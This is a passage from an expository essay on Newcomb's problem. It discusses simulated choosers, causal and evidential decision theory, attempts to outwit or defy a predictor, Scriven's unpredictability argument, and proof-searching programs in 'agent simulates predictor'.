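Her expected payoff is highest when p is 0.999833, which means taking both boxes about once in 6,000 times. It is then $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than she would get by always taking one box. Randomising helps because if only one simulated chooser takes both boxes, the other two outvote her. Occasional two-boxing therefore seldom costs the real chooser the million, and it sometimes gets her an extra $1,000.

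The woman can reach the same answer while she deliberates. She has a 1/4 chance of being real and a 3/4 chance of being one of the simulations. If she is a simulation, her choice matters only when the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The advantage of one-boxing is therefore

3/4 × 2p(1 − p) × 1,000,000 − 1/4 × 1,000

At p = 0.999833 this is zero. Two-boxing would be better at a slightly higher p and one-boxing at a slightly lower p, so she has no reason to move away from that value.

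The gain is only eight cents, but Neal thinks it refutes the idea that the real and simulated choosers are one person who necessarily makes the same choice.

The same formula also allows a much worse result. If the woman is sure that all the others will take both boxes, her choice can't change the majority, so CDT recommends that she take both as well. If they all reason like this, the real chooser gets only $1,000. Cooper and colleagues find a similar pattern in a related case. They prove that CDT permits the policy that would have been best to adopt in advance if the forecast varies smoothly with the chooser's policy and she has suitable beliefs about which version of herself she might be, but CDT can also permit worse policies.

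### Whether accurate prediction needs a simulation

Wolfgang, a reader of Aaronson's blog, objected that the predictor only has to forecast which boxes someone takes, which might involve only a small part of the brain. Aaronson answered that people can base this choice on any memory or feeling, so the predictor must be able to foresee all of those too. But it only needs to foresee what a person will do, and few people would base their choice on something like the number of letters in a name. Wolfgang later added that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor could check whether someone knew and accepted it.

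In answer to another reader, Aaronson said more precisely that the predictor must be able to forecast the choice and anything the choice might be sensitive to. This is more plausible, but it means the predictor might not need to simulate everyone. It could simulate people who might be swayed by a stray memory and use easier methods for people who made up their minds years ago. Someone in the second group has less reason to think she is a simulation. Even so, CDT would recommend one-boxing unless she was at least 99.8 percent sure that the predictor hadn't simulated her.

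It may be impossible to simulate anyone this well. Neal says current technology is nowhere near good enough, and quantum physics rules out copying a person's exact physical state without disturbing it. A rougher copy might be enough if thinking doesn't depend on the finest details, but nobody knows whether it does. Neal suspects that a predictor could in principle create a conscious being quite similar to the chooser, but that for some people this being would often choose differently. Aaronson (*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, 2013) also takes seriously the possibility that minds can't be copied perfectly, but warns that the puzzles copies would raise aren't evidence that copying is impossible.

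Computer programs are much easier to copy than people. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024) starts from the premise that someone who knows an AI agent's source code may be able to simulate it accurately, so the agent would be uncertain whether it was in the real world. Neal doesn't assume that the right choice for such a program is the same as for a person. It isn't clear, for example, whether two computers running identical copies of a program would produce two conscious beings or one.

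### Whether the simulation would be conscious

Someone who rejects functionalism might think the simulation would be a philosophical zombie, which behaves like a person but has no experiences. The woman knows she has experiences, so she could conclude that she is real. Neal says she should then treat the forecast like one that relies on groups, which for him means taking both boxes.

In a well-known argument against machine understanding, the philosopher John Searle imagines a man in a room who knows no Chinese but produces sensible replies in Chinese by following a program's rules for manipulating symbols. Searle concludes that a computer running the program wouldn't understand Chinese either. Neal replies that the man and the room together form a system that does understand it. Neal also distrusts intuitions about the case, because the man would have to work about a billion times faster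 than an ordinary person to run such a program in real time.

Even if the simulation were a zombie, it would have to reproduce the woman's reasoning to predict her accurately. If she reasons "I have experiences, so I must be real" and takes both boxes, the zombie will have gone through the same steps and taken both boxes too. Even though she is right that she is real, she will leave with only $1,000.

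Cooper and colleagues suggest that the argument might not need a conscious simulation. If the woman believes that something will act exactly as she does, perhaps she should treat it as a copy of herself, even if it is only a prediction in the predictor's mind. The argument would then also apply to predictors that don't simulate anyone. But it is hard to see how she could seriously wonder whether she was a forecast in a notebook, since she is thinking and the forecast isn't.

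### Whether she could tell which one she is

Elga (2004), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief*, defends an even split in a similar case. Dr. Evil learns that someone has made a duplicate of him, and Elga argues that Dr. Evil should be just as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is the original. Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, objects that principles like this usually confuse uncertainty with risk, where the probabilities are known, and that they tend to lead to incoherent views in some paradoxical cases.

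Aaronson adapts a puzzle from the philosopher Nick Bostrom to show how difficult it is to assign such probabilities. An experimenter flips a fair coin while a person is unconscious. On heads she makes a thousand copies of him and wakes each one in an identical white room, and on tails she wakes only him. Many people say that on waking he should still think heads and tails equally likely. But suppose 999 of the thousand rooms are blue on heads. By the same reasoning, if he wakes in a white room, he should be almost certain of tails, which many people find just as hard to accept.

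The woman doesn't need to settle this debate, because x only has to be above about 0.001. To justify taking both boxes under CDT, she would need strong evidence that she is real. Unexpected news from outside might provide it, but Neal requires an isolated room, because the predictor has to know everything around her that could affect her thoughts.

However, evidence that let her tell whether she was real or simulated could also make the forecast wrong. If she followed CDT and cared about the real chooser, she would take one box if she knew she was simulated and both if she knew she was real, so the predictor would wrongly expect her to take one. The predictor could promise to tell the real chooser that she is real, but to keep its forecast accurate it would have to tell the simulation the same thing, and then the message wouldn't help either of them work out which one she was.

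Neal sets aside a more practical worry, that there might be no real chooser and no money. This possibility lowers what the person deliberating can expect to gain, but it doesn't favour either option.

### Whether this is still Newcomb's problem

Unlike the chooser in the standard problem, the woman can't be sure that the predictor has already prepared the boxes. Neal accepts that this could violate his condition that choosers know the setup. If it does, he says, Newcomb's problem can't have a nearly perfect predictor.

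If it doesn't, CDT and EDT both recommend one-boxing when the predictor is nearly perfect. Many people find one-boxing most appealing in that case, but Neal argues that this is no reason to prefer EDT. He thinks CDT is right in every case, recommending two boxes when the predictor bases its prediction on groups and usually one when it simulates people.

A philosopher could stipulate that the woman knows she is real and that the predictor is almost never wrong. Neal thinks the philosopher should then give at least a hint of how the predictor could be right so often without either an accurate simulation or backward causation.

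## Whether a chooser can think past the prediction

Even if the woman knows that she is not a simulation, she might hope to outwit the predictor. The simplest plan is to lean towards taking only one box until the money is in place, and then take both. If it works, she gets $1,001,000.

### Switching at the last moment

Mackie's 1977 paper describes the character that would best suit this plan. The player should seem like someone who takes only the opaque box, and should perhaps begin by intending to, "but then change his mind at the last minute and take both boxes". If he plays repeatedly, he has to look like a reformed character at the start of every game and then give in to temptation again. Mackie recommends this only if players can systematically fool the predictor.

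A predictor that went by first inclinations would be easy to fool. With other predictors, the plan has to work very often to be worth trying. Before the examination, the woman could commit herself to one-boxing instead, as Burgess recommends. With R at 0.9, that is worth $900,000. If g is the probability that her pretence fools the predictor, then

U(pretend) = g × 1,000,000 + 1,000

Pretending is better only if g is above 0.899.

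Few people could succeed that often against a predictor with an accuracy of 0.9, because only one two-boxer in ten finds the million. People who switch at the last moment are two-boxers, so the predictor's mistakes about them count against its accuracy. The more of them there are, the better it must be at spotting them, even if it is right about every other two-boxer:

| Share of two-boxers who switch at the last moment | Lowest possible accuracy about them |
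|---|---|
| 10% | 0% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 50% | 80% |
| 100% | 90% |

The pretence can work 89.9 percent of the time only if switchers make up at most 11 percent of two-boxers. The woman therefore has to believe that her plan is unusual, although it is one of the more obvious ideas about the problem. Neal points out that such beliefs get harder to hold as the predictor's accuracy rises. She can tell herself that she belongs to an odd tenth of the population if the predictor is right 90 percent of the time, but at 99.99 percent she has to belong to an odd 0.01 percent.

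If she makes the plan before the examination, the predictor may detect that she really intends to take both boxes. If she thinks of it only afterwards, the predictor has no pretence to detect, but may have foreseen that she would think of it. Under EDT, taking both boxes is worth $101,000 however late she decides, as long as R still applies to her. Switching is rational under CDT, but only because it gains her $1,000.

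### Choosing at random

The woman could also toss a coin, but this is a poor idea under Nozick's rule that the opaque box stays empty for anyone the predictor expects to choose randomly. If the predictor foresees the toss, she gets nothing half the time and $1,000 the other half. Neal considers the rule unmotivated, since people often randomise sensibly in games. He compares it to leaving the box empty for anyone who uses logarithms while deliberating.

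Aaronson has a different rule, which Neal reports. If the predictor expects her to one-box with probability p, it fills the box with probability p. Her expected payoff is then

1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p)

EDT recommends setting p to 1 and CDT recommends setting it to 0, for the same reasons as in the standard problem. But the predictor may no longer be accurate, because what it puts in the box matches her choice with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is only 0.5 if she decides by tossing a coin.

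In Neal's example of people who one-box with probability 0.8 or 0.2, the predictor keeps to the usual rule and goes by each person's likelier choice. For every 1,000 choosers, this gives:

| Probability of one-boxing | Opaque box | Take one box | Take both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | $1,000,000 | 400 | 100 |
| 0.2 | Empty | 100 | 400 |

R is therefore 0.8. For a woman who has settled on a probability of 0.8, and so knows that the million is there, the forecast is certain to be right if she then takes one box and certain to be wrong if she takes both. Her overall probability that it is right is

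0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8

So she should agree that the predictor is 80 percent accurate, even about her, although she learns nothing more about the box from her act. Cases like this break Neal's usual condition about what choosers know, and for these he considers a weaker condition, which applies to the chooser's probability before she takes her act into account.

But her decision about how to randomise is still evidence about the prediction. Settling on 0.8 has an expected value of $1,000,200, and settling on 0.2 has an expected value of $800, so EDT strongly favours 0.8. Once she has settled on it, both EDT and CDT recommend ignoring the randomising device and taking both boxes. If many people did that, the predictor would lose its accuracy, so the example works only if choosers follow their devices.

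A good enough predictor would still predict choices made by some methods that look random. For example, the woman might decide to one-box if the digits of her phone number add up to an even number. She doesn't know the result until she adds them, but a predictor that simulates her thoughts could add them first. If she tossed a coin instead, the predictor might even simulate that. Neal thinks people seldom have any reason to randomise in the standard problem, unlike in his case with several unreliable simulations, where randomising earned eight cents.

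### When the chooser can see the forecast

If both boxes are transparent, the woman can see what the predictor forecast, and her choice can depend on it. There are four ways she could respond:

| How she responds | If the second box is full | If it is empty |
|---|---|---|
| One box, whatever she sees | Forecast right, $1,000,000 | Forecast wrong, $0 |
| Both boxes, whatever she sees | Forecast wrong, $1,001,000 | Forecast right, $1,000 |
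| One box if full, both if empty | Forecast right, $1,000,000 | Forecast right, $1,000 |
| Both boxes if full, one if empty | Forecast wrong, $1,001,000 | Forecast wrong, $0 |

Nobody can correctly forecast the choice of someone who sees the prediction and does the opposite, however much they know about her. If she instead does whatever was predicted, the predictor can't go wrong. Neal says that problems with transparent boxes are therefore "not entirely coherent". In these problems the forecast helps to cause the choice, while in the standard problem it has no influence on the choice.

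*Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that if several forecasts would each come true once the chooser heard them, the predictor can control what she does by picking which one to reveal. With a chooser of the third kind, it can decide whether she leaves with $1,000,000 or $1,000. But she has some control too, because the way she responds to forecasts determines which ones can come true. If she one-boxes whatever she sees, the only correct forecast is that she will one-box, so the predictor fills the box.

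The version of transparent boxes that Yudkowsky and Soares discuss avoids the incoherence. Their predictor considers only whether the chooser would leave the $1,000 if she saw both boxes full. A contrary chooser wouldn't, so the predictor leaves the second box empty. She sees this, takes only the empty box to be contrary, and gets nothing. The predictor was right about what she would have done if she had seen the million.

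### Scriven's argument

An opaque box hides the forecast, but a chooser who knew everything the predictor knew might be able to work it out. Scriven (1965) used this idea in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* to argue that some choices are unpredictable in principle. He calls people "contrapredictive" if they want above all to prove a predictor wrong, as poker players and generals sometimes do. Such a person values making an unpredicted choice more than getting her best option instead of her worst.

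Scriven also assumes that she chooses rationally, that she knows what information the predictor has, and that she can work out its consequences before she has to choose. His proof then goes like this:

1. Suppose the predictor's information implies that she will choose a certain option, and that she really will.
2. She has the same information, so she can work out that it implies this.
3. She realises that a rational predictor must have forecast that option.
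4. She chooses a different one, which contradicts the first step.

Scriven argues that if the chooser can work out any forecast and defy it, the predictor's information either contains a mistake or doesn't imply a forecast. Reversing the forecast doesn't help the predictor, because the chooser can work out the reversed forecast and defy that too. Keeping the forecast secret doesn't help either, because she can work it out without being told. He thinks someone could explain her choice afterwards, even if nobody could have predicted it, and he doesn't conclude that it has no cause.

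Scriven argues that a chooser could defy even a predictor that knew everything about her, and he supports this with an experiment on himself. Someone who knows little about him announces a guess about whether he will turn his head left or right, and he turns the other way. Each guess has an even chance of matching what an all-knowing psychologist would have said, so after ten rounds the chance that none of them matched is less than one in a thousand. The experiment is persuasive about announced forecasts, but it doesn't show that he could work out an all-knowing psychologist's forecast for himself.

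### Who has time to finish

Scriven's argument assumes that the predictor and the chooser can both finish their calculations. Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), call this the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it. The predictor needs enough time to finish, since otherwise its failure shows only that it was too slow. The chooser also has to finish, or she won't know what to defy. But how much calculating each has to do depends on how much the other does.

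As a simple illustration, suppose that each has to trace every step of the other's calculation and then take at least one more. If the predictor can take P steps and the chooser A steps, both can finish only if

P ≥ A + 1 and A ≥ P + 1

A predictor and a chooser can't each take more steps than the other. If the predictor can take more, it finishes its calculation but the chooser doesn't finish hers, so she can't deliberately defy the forecast. If she can take more, the predictor has to guess.

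Lewis and Richardson think the premise is easy to overlook because the statement that both "can do enough" is ambiguous. For any chooser, there could be a predictor with enough computing power to forecast her, and for any predictor, there could be a chooser with enough to defeat it. It doesn't follow that a predictor and a chooser could both finish when they face each other. Scriven needs a single chooser who would defeat every possible predictor, but he has shown at most that for each predictor there could be some chooser who would defeat it.

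He might suppose instead that the chooser can postpone her choice for as long as she needs. Lewis and Richardson reply that the predictor could then have unlimited time too. If either finished calculating, the other could also finish, and the Compatibility Premise would be true. If the premise is false, neither ever finishes, and Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

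This reply is strong when the forecast is hidden, but it doesn't help a predictor that has to display its forecast, since anyone who can see into the box can defy the forecast without calculating anything. They also object that the premise leads to Scriven's conclusion, which wouldn't persuade Scriven.

The woman in Newcomb's problem wants money, so she isn't contrapredictive. Once she knew what was in the opaque box, both CDT and EDT would recommend taking both boxes, even if that made the forecast right. Defying a forecast of two-boxing would mean giving up $1,000 just to prove the predictor wrong. If the predictor knows she can work out its forecast, it can therefore expect her to take both boxes, and so it can leave the opaque one empty.

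### When knowing the forecast makes the chooser worse off

People who study decision theory for computer programs call this problem "agent simulates predictor". The chooser is a program with much more computing power than the predictor, which ought to be an advantage:

1. The program simulates the predictor and learns what it forecast.
2. Whatever the forecast was, the program now knows what is in the box, and taking both boxes pays $1,000 more.
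3. The predictor is too slow to simulate the program, but it can work out that the program will reason in this way. It forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty.
4. The program takes both boxes and gets $1,000.

A program that couldn't simulate the predictor might have taken one box and found the million. The predictor needs less computing power because it doesn't have to trace every step, only determine that the program will take both boxes whatever it calculates.

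The forum post *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* formalizes the problem as two programs that search for mathematical proofs. The chooser looks for a proof that one of its options leads to $1,001,000, then to $1,000,000, then to $1,000, then to nothing. It acts on the first proof it finds, or takes both boxes if it finds none. The predictor looks for a proof of what the chooser will do, and fills the box only if it proves the chooser will take one box.

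One program uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers, and can search through proofs of any length. The other uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. These are stronger, and can prove that whatever Peano arithmetic proves is true, but this program considers only proofs up to a certain length. The result depends on which program has which axioms:

| Chooser | Predictor | Result |
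|---|---|---|
| ZFC, limited search | Peano arithmetic, unlimited search | Takes one box, which is full |
| Peano arithmetic, unlimited search | ZFC, limited search | Takes both boxes, and the opaque one is empty |

In the first case, the chooser can prove that the predictor will forecast one-boxing if and only if the chooser takes one box. It can therefore prove that one-boxing leads to $1,000,000, and it can't prove that anything leads to $1,001,000, so it takes one box. In the second case, the chooser can trace the predictor's entire search. If the box is full, the chooser can prove that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, and if the box is empty, it can prove that taking both leads to $1,000. It takes both either way, and the predictor can prove this quickly.

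The two choosers differ in computing power, and only the first can prove that the predictor is trustworthy. A comment on the post points out that the second chooser's axioms can't establish that the predictor's are consistent, so two-boxing might be the right response in that case.

One solution is for the chooser not to run the simulation. A person could decide not to look, but it is harder to give a program a general rule for when to stop thinking. Another solution is to learn the forecast and one-box anyway. FDT recommends this when both boxes are transparent, but Schwarz calls that recommendation "insane".

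The woman could not reproduce a calculation based on a scan of her brain with pencil and paper. But she could be in a similar position if the predictor used a simple method, such as reading her first inclination, and expected her to figure that out.

### Whether free choice limits prediction

In *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, the philosopher Amanda Askell suggests that if people are free to choose between their options, nobody can always predict what they will do, even with full information about them and their situation, and even if they don't choose randomly. Unlike Levi's thesis that deliberation crowds out prediction, this limit would allow people to predict their own choices sometimes, but it would also apply to predictions that others make.

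Her example is a machine that predicts what people will do next with 99 percent accuracy. Bob is a rebel. If he learns that someone thinks he is at least 50 percent likely to do something, he doesn't do it, and if the probability is lower, he does. The machine predicts him well as long as he doesn't see its predictions. The researchers then ask it what he will do if they show him its answer.

Askell identifies three assumptions that can't all be true:

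- Prediction: some process accurately predicts the outcome of every process.
- Rebellion: some process always does something other than what a prediction says it will do.
- Co-implementation: the second process can run using the first one's predictions.

Askell considers giving up each of the three assumptions. Giving up the third would mean that the machine somehow breaks down whenever the researchers try to show Bob its answer, which she finds unsatisfactory. Giving up the second would mean that Bob can't rebel. She thinks this might be defensible if Bob is predicting himself, because he may be unable to avoid forming an accurate prediction between deciding and acting, but it is much less plausible when someone else makes the prediction. That leaves the first assumption. People give up a similar assumption in computer science because of a famous result that no program can determine, for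 every program, whether it will eventually stop. Askell adds that the limit she identifies may not be very worrying, since it comes from cases where the prediction influences what it predicts.

The argument doesn't seem to depend on Bob's freedom or his deliberation. A light wired to switch off when a screen shows "on", and on when it shows "off", would defeat the machine just as well. The argument also doesn't show that Bob is unpredictable to everyone. The researchers could correctly write in a private notebook that he won't do it if the machine shows him 70 percent. Scriven considered such a third person, and replied that the chooser might know what that person knows and want to defy them as well. But then the chooser must also be able to work out the third person's forecast in time, which Lewis and Richardson dispute.

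Scriven discusses the economist Herbert Simon's proof that pollsters can, in some circumstances, publish a forecast that influences the vote and still be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that when a published forecast gives a candidate x percent, 70 − 0.25x percent of people vote for her. A forecast of 56 percent will then come true. Scriven replies that this can fail if the vote changes abruptly when the forecast crosses 50 percent, because some voters switch sides when they hear who is going to win. Bob's response also changes abruptly at 50 percent, so no number the machine could show him would be a good forecast.

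### What "reliable" has to mean

These results need different kinds of reliability:

| Result | What the predictor has to get right |
|---|---|
| Pretending to be a one-boxer doesn't pay | The final choices of people who plan to switch, not just those of two-boxers in general |
| EDT recommends one-boxing in the standard problem | Choices of both kinds, with the same accuracy given everything the chooser knows |
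| Neal's randomisers face a predictor with an accuracy of 0.8 | Which choice each person is more likely to make |
| A contrary chooser can face transparent boxes | What she would do if she saw the million, not what she will actually do |
| Lewis and Richardson's predictor succeeds | The choices of people who can't finish calculating its forecast |
| "Agent simulates predictor" leaves the chooser with $1,000 | What the chooser does after learning the forecast |

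None of them needs a predictor that is right about every possible chooser in every situation. Neal doesn't consider perfect predictors, because he can't see how one could exist or how a chooser could be certain she faced one. He also allows a predictor to fail with a few unusual people, but not with those who follow the decision rules the problem is meant to test. If careful two-boxers could regularly fool the predictor by switching late, two-boxers would find the million almost as often as one-boxers, and EDT would recommend taking both boxes too.
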